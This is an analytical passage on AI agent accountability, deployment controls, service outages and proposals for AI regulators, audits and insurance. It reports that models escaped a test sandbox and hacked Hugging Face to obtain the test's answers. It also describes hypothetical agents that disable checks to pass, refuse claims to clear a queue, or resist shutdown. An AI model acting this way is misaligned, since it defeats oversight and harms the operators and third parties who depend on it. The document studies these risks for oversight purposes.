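The argument starts from the threat of dismissal, which can deter a clerk but not an AI agent. DeBardeleben accepts that this threat is often weak and not always fair. But the clerk knows about it before paying a refund, so it can affect the decision.

If the agent pays the wrong person, engineers can retrain it, remove its tools or switch it off. These measures may prevent another wrong payment, but they give the agent no personal stake in avoiding one. The airline and its staff bear the consequences. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

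More capable models would not remove the problem. DeBardeleben imagines an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a tolerance or switching off the check that revealed the fault. If its deployment rewarded finished runs, it might do this even if it predicted that scientists would lose evidence as a result. Similarly, the airline's agent could clear its queue by refusing every claim that takes a long time to check.

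Developers might one day build AI systems that care about their own future, so that penalties could deter such systems. DeBardeleben considers this possible but risky, because a system that cares about its future might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority.

He separates four mechanisms that people often treat as solutions to the same problem.

| Mechanism | Acts on | At the airline | Limit |
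|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Training makes the agent less likely to take shortcuts | Gives the agent no stake in the outcome |
| Accountability | The person who acts | A clerk can lose the job over a dishonest refund | Does not transfer to an AI agent |
| Liability | The deployer or vendor | The airline has to compensate passengers | Reaches the agent only through the airline's choices |
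| Structural trust | The operating setup | Limits, approvals and logs keep payments reviewable and reversible | Does not turn the agent into a responsible actor |

Alignment can fail, and a court can award damages only after the harm, so DeBardeleben concludes that the deployer has to build controls into the deployment itself. His main principle is separation of duties: the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. The reviewer needs a different task or its own information, because a second copy of the same model may miss the same errors as the first.

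### The July 2026 incident and the US guidance

DeBardeleben's motivating case is an accident during testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that it had been testing several of its models for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, when they escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models.

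DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue" because, on the evidence he had, it kept pursuing its assigned objective after the containment failed. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), only partly supports this. It describes the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks and reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks altogether. But it supports his larger point by reporting that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards of its public products to this evaluation, and that a team noticed early signs in late May but their significance was not conveyed to the people who handled a related security problem in July.

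Similar incidents followed at Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies said that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations that summer, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance on preparing for such events.

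NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It calls AI systems "super intelligence", the US government's current term. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

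They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The airline could sort its agent's failures as follows:

- **The agent cancels a return flight that nobody asked it to touch.** This is a control incident, if the airline considers it significant.
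- **The agent tries to delete booking records and a permission blocks it.** This is probably a near-miss.
- **The agent miscalculates a refund.** This is an ordinary failure and falls under neither definition.
- **A passenger hides an instruction in a claim and tricks the agent into overpaying.** This isn't a control incident, because the guidance treats actions caused by such an attack as instructed.

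A count of control incidents therefore can't replace the airline's count of failures. Near-misses are still useful evidence, because blocked attempts should be more common than disasters. If the airline also records how many requests the agent handled, it can work out how often the agent tries something forbidden, which is half of the calculation behind the limit for destroyed records.

The agencies recommend narrow access, strict limits on network connections, fast ways to stop an agent, and regular drills. They also ask organisations to score the severity of incidents, but list severity scores among the areas for future work, so each organisation has to devise its own scale for now. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress earlier that month that companies relied almost entirely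 on AI for this monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. NIST also plans to revise its general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

### Seven controls

DeBardeleben lists seven controls for a deployment but attaches no measurements to them. The airline could add its own, as in the last column.

| Control | For the refund agent | What the airline could measure |
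|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege tools | It can refund only to the original card, up to $500, and cannot delete records | Permissions it has not used for three months |
| Sandboxed execution | It tries a booking change on a copy of the record first | Share of faulty changes that the trial reveals |
| Dual control | A clerk approves any payment to a new account | Share of planted bad payments that the clerk approves |
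| Immutable logging | A log it cannot edit keeps the claim, fare rule, decision and approver | Share of sampled refunds that an auditor can reconstruct |
| Uncertainty gates | It does not pay if the rules are unclear or an earlier payment may have gone through | Share of unclear test claims that it pays anyway |
| Rollback and stop | Payments wait an hour before leaving, and staff have a stop switch outside the agent | Minutes to stop the agent, and share of wrong payments recovered |
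| Continuous evaluation | Staff test the other six controls every month, including in busy weeks | Change in each result over time |

DeBardeleben calls his table "a checklist, not a maturity model". He wants the level of control to match the assessed risk, but gives no method for assessing that risk, no acceptable failure rate and no rule for when the controls are sufficient. An airline could adopt all seven controls and still not know whether its agent deletes the booking records once in a million requests or once in a billion.

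The choice matters because controls take a lot of staff time. If a clerk took ten minutes to approve each refund, dual control on all of them would take about 1,670 hours a month. Approving only the riskiest 5% would take 83 hours, but the airline needs data on where the agent fails to choose that 5%.

OpenAI's account of the July incident has some of the numbers that DeBardeleben's checklist lacks. In a test it built afterwards, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. So the setup around a model can greatly change how often it fails, as DeBardeleben argues. But OpenAI designed the test around behaviour it already knew about, so the reduction may be smaller for other kinds of failure.

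OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity when its monitors raise an alert of the highest severity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the specification's maximum of 1,000 requests a day, the airline's agent could pay about 21 refunds in 30 minutes, worth at most $10,500 in total.

But the 30 minutes begin only when somebody receives an alert. At OpenAI, nearly eight weeks passed between the early signs in late May and the alert that led to the discovery on 19 July. The airline's agent would handle about 18,000 requests in that time. The airline therefore needs to measure how long it takes to notice a failure, as well as how long it takes to stop the agent.

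### Is this ordinary safety under a new name?

Narrow permissions, logs and staged changes are already standard practice in well-run computer centres. DeBardeleben raises this objection himself and says that it "has force". He replies that these controls take on a new role once software chooses actions under uncertainty. The deployer exercises its responsibility through them, after an action is proposed and before it is carried out.

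Even granting that the controls are old, DeBardeleben's argument has a practical consequence. If the airline replaces a clerk with an agent and gives it the clerk's login, the agent has the same permissions but doesn't face the threat of dismissal. On his view, it should therefore have narrower permissions than the clerk, even if it makes no more mistakes.

How much narrower depends on how much the threat achieved, which he doesn't estimate. The threat should deter fraud and deliberate shortcuts. It probably does much less to prevent honest mistakes, such as misreading a fare rule, which may account for most wrong refunds by both clerks and agents. Careful employers don't rely on the threat alone, since they separate duties among human staff too.

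### Does corporate liability already suffice?

DeBardeleben argues that a company deploying AI has to turn its liability into preventive controls. A critic could say that liability is enough, since the law already holds companies, rather than the devices themselves, responsible for autopilots and medical devices. DeBardeleben calls this partly right, and he doesn't want to shift blame from the deployer to the model. But he considers who is liable after a failure a separate question from what stops the action beforehand.

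I think he overstates the difference in timing. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to install controls before any harm occurs, and this is one of the main purposes of liability.

A better argument for requiring controls is that companies often don't expect to pay in full for the harm they cause. A passenger who receives $10 too little is unlikely to sue. Or suppose passengers bore the $50 million loss from destroyed booking records, and the airline had only $30 million in reserves to compensate them. If the chance of this loss were 1 in 1,000 each month, the airline could expect to pay $30,000 a month towards an expected harm of $50,000, so it would have too little reason to spend money on backups. DeBardeleben doesn't make this argument, though it would strengthen his case.

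### How often AI services go down

AI services are also literally becoming infrastructure, because other organisations' work stops when these services fail. The companies publish their services' availability on status pages. The table combines OpenAI's figures for December 2025 to March 2026 with those Anthropic published on 10 June and 26 August 2026. The April figure for Anthropic comes from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), and the September figure for ChatGPT comes from Notebookcheck.

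| Service | Period ending | Reported uptime | Equivalent downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| ChatGPT | March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |
| Claude API | Late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
| Claude API | 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| claude.ai | 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| Claude API | 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
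| claude.ai | 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| ChatGPT | Early September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |

An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model, so the API's availability is the relevant figure for the airline. Uptime Institute called the Claude API's 99.05% availability substandard for enterprise services. Even at 99.46%, 54 of the airline's 10,000 monthly requests would arrive while the API was down, over five times the number of serious failures the airline's specification allows. But most refunds can wait two hours, so the airline should count delays separately from wrong payments. An agent that rebooks stranded passengers during a storm would need much better availability.

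Mishra and colleagues studied such status data in 2024, combining failure rates with resilience engineering, which also considers how quickly a system recovers. An uptime percentage alone can reveal little about either. Anthropic's log for 12–26 August 2026 lists 15 incidents. Ten of them affected the models or the API, about one every day and a half, and these lasted about two hours on average.

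Those ten incidents cover about 19 hours, but the API's uptime of 99.46% means only 11.7 hours of downtime in the full 90 days. Anthropic must therefore count some incidents only partly or not at all, presumably because they raised error rates on certain models without stopping the whole service. OpenAI warns that its own figures are averages across models, subscription tiers and types of error, and that a customer's availability may differ, so an airline that depends on one model should record its own failed calls.

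A model can also become unavailable for legal reasons. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DeBardeleben writes that Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic announced the suspension on 12 June and Fable 5's return on 30 June. Those 18 days are a fifth of the 90-day period in which the API's reported uptime was 99.46%, so that figure clearly doesn't count them as downtime.

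### Outages and shared suppliers

User complaints suggest that disruption has increased. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of US reports to its outage tracker, Downdetector. Ookla counted a day as disrupted if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, disrupted days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

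Part of that rise reflects Claude's growth. Ookla calculated the median over the whole period, including early 2025, when Claude received almost no reports. As more people use a service, the same fault produces more complaints and is more likely to pass a threshold based partly on months with few reports. The analysis is better evidence that more people notice Claude's outages than that Claude fails more often.

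Several outages affected many products at once:

- On 3 October 2025, claude.ai, the Claude API and Claude Code went down together. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* (2025) records that all services were back within two and a half hours.
- Later that month, failures at the cloud providers Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure spread to AI users.
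- On 28 April 2026, a fault lasting 78 minutes made claude.ai unavailable and raised errors on the API, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026).
- On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's APIs, ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex all had raised error rates. The Next Web (2026) counted this as OpenAI's fourth disruption in four days.
- On 12 and 13 November 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 disrupted Claude's email and calendar tools for more than 24 hours, as Anthropic (2026) reported.

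The November case matters for agents, because an agent whose model works perfectly is still useless if it can't reach the booking system.

An airline could keep a second provider in reserve, but this helps only if the two don't fail together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to other companies that use it. Nobody had confirmed a common cause.

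OpenAI's routing error lasted 34 minutes, all during Anthropic's outage. If ChatGPT and claude.ai failed independently at their reported rates, they would be down at the same time for only about three minutes in 90 days. One overlap does not prove a shared cause, since a 34-minute overlap about every three years would give the same average. But companies that rent the same computing centre can fail together, and customers may not know which centres their providers use. The airline would also have to run its full set of tests on the reserve model before an outage, because switching models creates a new system.

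### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators already supervise some technology companies whose failure could disrupt many banks at once. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the European supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

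The list still affects AI indirectly. Google and Microsoft sell AI models through their clouds, and Anthropic offers Claude through all three. A bank that gets Claude this way is buying from a supervised supplier, although Anthropic itself is not on the list. The Act also requires banks to manage the risks of their other technology suppliers, so a bank that buys directly from an AI developer has to address outages and exit plans in its contract.

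The UK has had a similar regime since January 2025, under which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any, and urged it to include AI and cloud providers that the financial sector depends on.

Neither regime protects an airline's refund agent. The airline has to negotiate its own guarantees on uptime and notice of a model's withdrawal, and keep enough trained clerks to take over. A three-hour outage on an ordinary day would leave the clerks about 42 requests, or seven hours of work. An 18-day suspension like Fable 5's would leave them 6,000 requests, or 1,000 hours of work.

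## Who would set and enforce reliability standards for AI?

The airline has to negotiate its own guarantees because no US regulator sets a failure limit for AI services. Similarly, until 2007, American electricity companies followed reliability rules written by their own industry association, and nobody could fine them for breaking those rules.

### How the US grid does it

On 14 August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room while power lines sagged into trees. The operators did not realise what was happening, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint investigation by the two countries found violations of the voluntary reliability standards and recommended making them mandatory. Congress authorised mandatory standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first took effect in June 2007.

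The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a decades-old industry association, writes and enforces reliability rules for the power grid. Congress gave it the job of writing them, as Christopher Covino explains in an essay for CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees them. This makes NERC a self-regulatory organisation, funded by its industry and supervised by the government. Electricity customers ultimately pay for it through their bills.

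Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard. Under the process it has used for most of its time as a regulator, a drafting team of mostly industry engineers writes the text and publishes it for comment. Ten groups then vote, including transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies. The standard passes if three quarters of the ballot pool take part and two thirds of the weighted vote favours it. NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back but can't rewrite it. FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject.

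Six regional organisations check compliance. They audit the most important grid operators at least every three years, and companies also report their own violations. A company can contest a penalty, and FERC can review it. The maximum penalty is now more than $1.5 million per violation per day. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a blackout in 2008.

Some of the standards set numerical requirements. For example, when a large power plant fails suddenly, the operators responsible for balancing supply and demand have 15 minutes to restore the balance. NERC can enforce this because every operator calculates the imbalance the same way from metered data.

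Planners use a different number, "one day in ten years". In the region that covers much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic, a NERC standard requires them to calculate how much spare capacity would keep the expected number of days with a shortage at 0.1 a year. That is an average chance of about 1 in 3,650 on any day. The criterion doesn't measure severity, so a shortage that cuts off one town counts as much as one that blacks out a state. The standard requires only the calculation, because Congress did not let NERC or FERC order anyone to build power plants.

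### Proposals to copy the model for AI

Covino wrote his essay for CEPA after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in July 2024 and Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights. He objected that Delta faced investigations while CrowdStrike would probably escape legal consequences. (Delta later sued CrowdStrike, and a Georgia judge let much of the case proceed.) He compared US policy on AI to regulating drivers but not carmakers, and proposed a body like NERC to write and enforce standards for AI developers, which could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He didn't say what the body would test or whether it could stop a release.

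Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) modelled on bodies such as NERC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervision. Its members would be developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, until a capability test replaces that threshold. At first, auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. Later, they could also test models against common benchmarks for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework.

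Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July 2026. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes the standards body he proposes. Companies would submit models to the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deployment in the United States.

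Neither plan covers enforcement in much detail. Thomas (2026) tries to address it in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Under his design, the staff of a FINRA-like body would audit developers' practices from data selection to monitoring after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. Developers could appeal to the body's board, then to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

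| | CEPA essay | Google's FARO | Hassabis's body | Thomas's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | AI developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, plus companies that deploy foreign or open models |
| What it tests | Not specified | Procedures, later dangerous capabilities | Dangerous capabilities | Practices and safety across a model's life |
| Who pays | Not specified | Industry | Industry | A levy on computing providers, who pass it on |
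| Who can block a release | Not specified | No explicit power | Not specified, though review becomes a condition of release | The body, through mandatory tests, with the agency able to suspend models later |
| Ordinary reliability | Probably in scope | Left to existing law | Not in scope | Not in scope |

Under the last three plans, the airline could use a model that had passed every test and still not know how often it would get refunds wrong. Google argues that everyday uses of AI don't need a new regulator because existing laws already apply to them. A critique in Tech Policy Press replies that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem when it makes this distinction.

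The line is defensible for tests before release. An airline can learn from wrong refunds and stop its agent, but nobody can safely learn by trial and error how well a model helps to make a virus. Grid regulation is divided in a similar way. NERC covers power plants and long-distance lines. Most outages start on local lines, where state regulators track how many minutes customers go without power and often set targets. The AI proposals include an equivalent of NERC but not of the state regulators. Existing law gives passengers a remedy, as in the Air Canada case, but only after a failure, and it doesn't provide failure rates that an airline could use to compare suppliers.

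### Where Washington stands in December 2026

No body yet sets and enforces reliability standards for AI. The Trump administration was considering creating one in July, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would supervise the new body, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations, but FERC has such authority over NERC. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it went no further.

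The administration instead has a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

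According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Read literally, that covers wrong refunds as well as cyberattacks. But it has the same weakness as the ISO/IEC definition based on "intended behaviour", because it includes no limit on how often a system may depart from the intention and no rule for cases where the designer and the airline intended different things.

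In early December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist, and nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

Congress has moved slowly. The original FRONTIER Act of 23 July would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals at the start of December.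 All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Form | Who tests the models | How it controls releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
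| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

None of these bills would limit how often an AI service may fail in ordinary use. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Depending on how Congress words it, that might cover an agent that cancels a stranger's booking. Most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened this month, they would not apply until mid-2028. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

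### Would the industry write weak rules?

Companies that write their own rules have a reason to make them easy to meet. Macey, Welton and Wiseman raise this concern about NERC in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024). They argue that industry-led regulation is adapting badly to a grid with more wind and solar power, and they favour stronger public control.

NERC's record on cold weather supports their criticism. In February 2011, power plants froze in Texas and the Southwest, and millions of customers lost electricity. Staff at FERC and NERC recommended that plants prepare better for winter, but NERC relied on voluntary guidance for years. Plants froze again in February 2021, and more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lost power. The first NERC standards that required plants to prepare for the cold took effect in April 2023.

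Thomas proposes two safeguards against this. Independent members should outnumber industry members on the board, as they do 12 to 10 on FINRA's. If the body fails to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency should be able to impose its own. FERC can order NERC to write a standard but can't write one itself. The SEC has more power over FINRA, since it can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" its rules.

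Thomas also expects members to want their rivals inspected, because each rule burdens some developers more than others. This should help enforce a rule that mainly burdens one company, but would help much less with a rule that slows every release equally, which all the developers might prefer to leave unenforced. The industry's small size makes this worse. If the accord's six signatories had one vote each and needed a two-thirds majority, any three of them could block a rule. At NERC, customers and government bodies also vote.

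AI companies can also gain influence through funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of defining what "safe" means. *Financial Crises Teach Us...* (Steele, 2026) draws the broader lesson from finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

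### How much power can a private body have?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has the opposite worry, that self-regulation will turn into government regulation. Congress first let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC's powers in reserve. In 1975, after gaps had appeared in this self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and discipline.

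Cato expects the same to happen to an AI body, partly because the Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give to private organisations. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have comparable power. Its decisions may be unconstitutional if the government supervises it loosely, but government review of every important decision would remove the speed that justified creating it.

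Cato proposes several small private bodies, each answering to an agency with expertise in its field. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The government would make, or promptly review, any decision to punish a company or block a model.

This would make it harder to deal with a model that is dangerous in several ways at once, and Cato accepts that developers might look for the most lenient body. Cato doesn't apply the idea to ordinary reliability, but it could work better there than a single frontier regulator would. For example, the Department of Transportation already enforces rules on airline refunds, so it is better suited to judge an AI agent that handles them than a body of bioweapons experts would be.

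Thomas thinks a private board would be more independent than a federal agency, because the president can now dismiss the heads of agencies at will but could not dismiss the board. But under his design, the supervising agency would approve the body's rules and budget and could veto new board members, so a president who controlled the agency would still have considerable influence.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle, since a standards body brings competitors together to decide whose products may be sold. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the leading maker of a safety device helped to run the committee that interpreted the engineering society's boiler-safety code. He and others used that position to obtain a letter suggesting that a new rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed it to customers. The US Supreme Court held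 the society itself liable.

Thomas says that Congress would have to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. In the meantime, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. An exception for sharing tests and incident reports would be fairly easy to defend. One that lets developers agree on release dates is harder to justify, because a delay meant to protect the public can also protect a company whose product isn't ready.

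### What would the inspectors measure?

Nguyen and colleagues, who include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at NIST, write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models reach the maximum score on benchmarks, testers often don't report their uncertainty, and a certificate goes out of date when the system changes. They recommend that an early standards body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, and that the body state openly that its findings are provisional.

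This is sensible for dangerous capabilities. Ordinary reliability is easier to measure, but companies don't define failure in the same way. A regulator that required 99.9% reliability without defining failure would reward the company with the narrowest definition.

Even with a common definition, an inspector would need a lot of data. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 and the inspector checks 500 refunds, an agent exactly at the limit would show no failures 61% of the time, and one that fails twice as often would show none 37% of the time. To get that much data, the inspector would have to rely on the airline's own logs and check that the airline kept them honestly, much as financial auditors do with a company's accounts.

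A regulator could start with a rule like the one-day-in-ten-years standard, which requires planners to calculate a number but not to meet it. Companies would have to define failure in advance, record failures and usage, and report both along with the system's version. After a few years, the regulator could use these reports to set limits. Until then, it would have little evidence for setting a single limit for every refund agent or medical assistant.

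### Auditors without a regulator

Auditors can work without waiting for Congress to act, as the White House accord assumes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how thorough an audit is. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, while AAL-4, the highest level, is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

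AALs resemble the safety integrity levels (SILs) of industrial control systems, which limit how often a safety function may fail, but they indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. A company could get a terrible result from an AAL-4 audit, so an airline that sees "AAL-2" in a sales brochure still has to ask what the auditors found.

Proposals differ on how much access auditors should have. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to information that isn't public. Google proposes that auditors work from predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, and submit their final reports confidentially to the FARO. Companies could respond to the findings before the report is final. Google's rules would protect trade secrets, but auditors could miss evidence like the examples that made METR doubt Anthropic's monitoring, which were withheld from the public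 version of Anthropic's report.

Certification is the most common private route for companies that build agents. Some certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, cover how an organisation manages AI rather than how often its systems fail. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a standard for agents themselves, AIUC-1, in 2025. Its six parts cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. For the reliability part, a company seeking certification must have controls against made-up answers and unsafe tool calls, and outside testers must check both. Certificates last a year, with further tests at least every quarter.

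This is closer to what the airline needs than any of the frontier proposals, because it covers ordinary mistakes and repeats the tests as the agent changes. But as first published, it set no common maximum failure rate, so two certified refund agents could differ tenfold in how often they pay the wrong amount. The airline should therefore ask for the test results along with the certificate.

AIUC also arranges insurance for certified agents. This combination has a precedent from the 1890s, when American insurers were paying for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment and backed the testing laboratory that became UL. An insurer that pays for failures loses money if its standard is too lax, so it has a better incentive than an auditor who is paid the same whatever happens. That incentive is weaker for a company that earns commission on policies while other insurers pay the claims.

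### What insurers would need to know

An insurer prices a policy by multiplying the expected number of failures by their average cost, then adding a margin for uncertainty and expenses. It needs a definition of failure that can be used to settle claims, the amount of use, the failure rate per use, and the cost of each failure. It also needs to know how likely its customers' AI systems are to fail at the same time.

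Suppose the airline handles 120,000 requests a year and wants to insure against severe failures, such as paying the wrong person, which cost it $20,000 each. If the agent is at its limit of one severe failure in 100,000 requests, the insurer should expect 1.2 failures a year, costing a total of $24,000.

But the insurer doesn't know the true failure rate and would learn little from a year without a severe failure. An agent at the limit has a 30% chance of such a year, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate afterwards is one in 40,000. At that bound, the expected cost would rise to $60,000. If the true rate is one in a million, the expected cost is only $2,400, so a cautious insurer would charge many times too much to cover a good agent.

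Insurers normally solve this problem by pooling risks. At the same failure rate, an insurer covering 100 similar airlines would see about 120 severe failures in 12 million requests a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 18%. Expected losses would be $2.4 million a year, and actual losses would vary little from year to year.

But the airlines may all use the same model. Suppose an update makes each of the 100 agents send 20 refunds to the wrong people before anybody notices. The insurer would face 2,000 claims worth $40 million in total, almost 17 years of expected losses at once. The CrowdStrike update also caused losses at many companies at once. Parametrix, a company that analyses cloud outages, estimated that the update cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%.

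Insurers have much less data than this calculation requires. Incident collections rarely record how much a system was used, and benchmark scores can't be converted into expected claims. A vendor's logs could supply a failure rate, but only for the version that produced them, and a vendor whose logs show many failures has little reason to share them. Waymo is an exception because it has a stable definition of harm, a count of miles driven, and years of liability claims.

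The insurance market reflects these gaps. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Other insurers sell cover that depends on less information. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when a system performs well below its level in an initial test. Such a policy might pay, for example, if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

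Such a policy is practical now because it needs a good baseline test but no industry-wide failure rate. It could still miss what matters to the airline, because a tenfold rise in wrong refunds may lower the agent's score by less than one percentage point. The airline would do better with a trigger based on the number of failures, such as more than 15 serious ones in a month.

Insurance is least useful for the airline's worst case, the loss of its booking records. A $50 million loss with a 1 in 1,000 chance each month has an expected cost of $600,000 a year, but no insurer has claims data to confirm that probability. An insurer could cap the payout well below $50 million, or require tested backups and a database permission that blocks bulk deletion before offering any cover.

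## What do existing AI risk-management standards require, and how do the proposals compare?

If an insurer asks the airline how it manages its refund agent's risks, the airline will probably name a standard. Three are in wide use. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by NIST, is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, and companies can get a certificate for meeting it. The EU AI Act is a law. Dhiman (2026) warns in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* against treating the three as interchangeable, because they also govern different things. NIST's framework covers the work of managing risk, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, and the Act covers particular AI systems and the companies that supply or use them.

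An airline that wants a reliable refund agent needs to know whether each of the three documents defines reliability, names a way to measure it, sets a limit, and requires a count of uses as well as failures, and whether anyone outside the company checks the result. None of the documents meets all five criteria.

### NIST's framework

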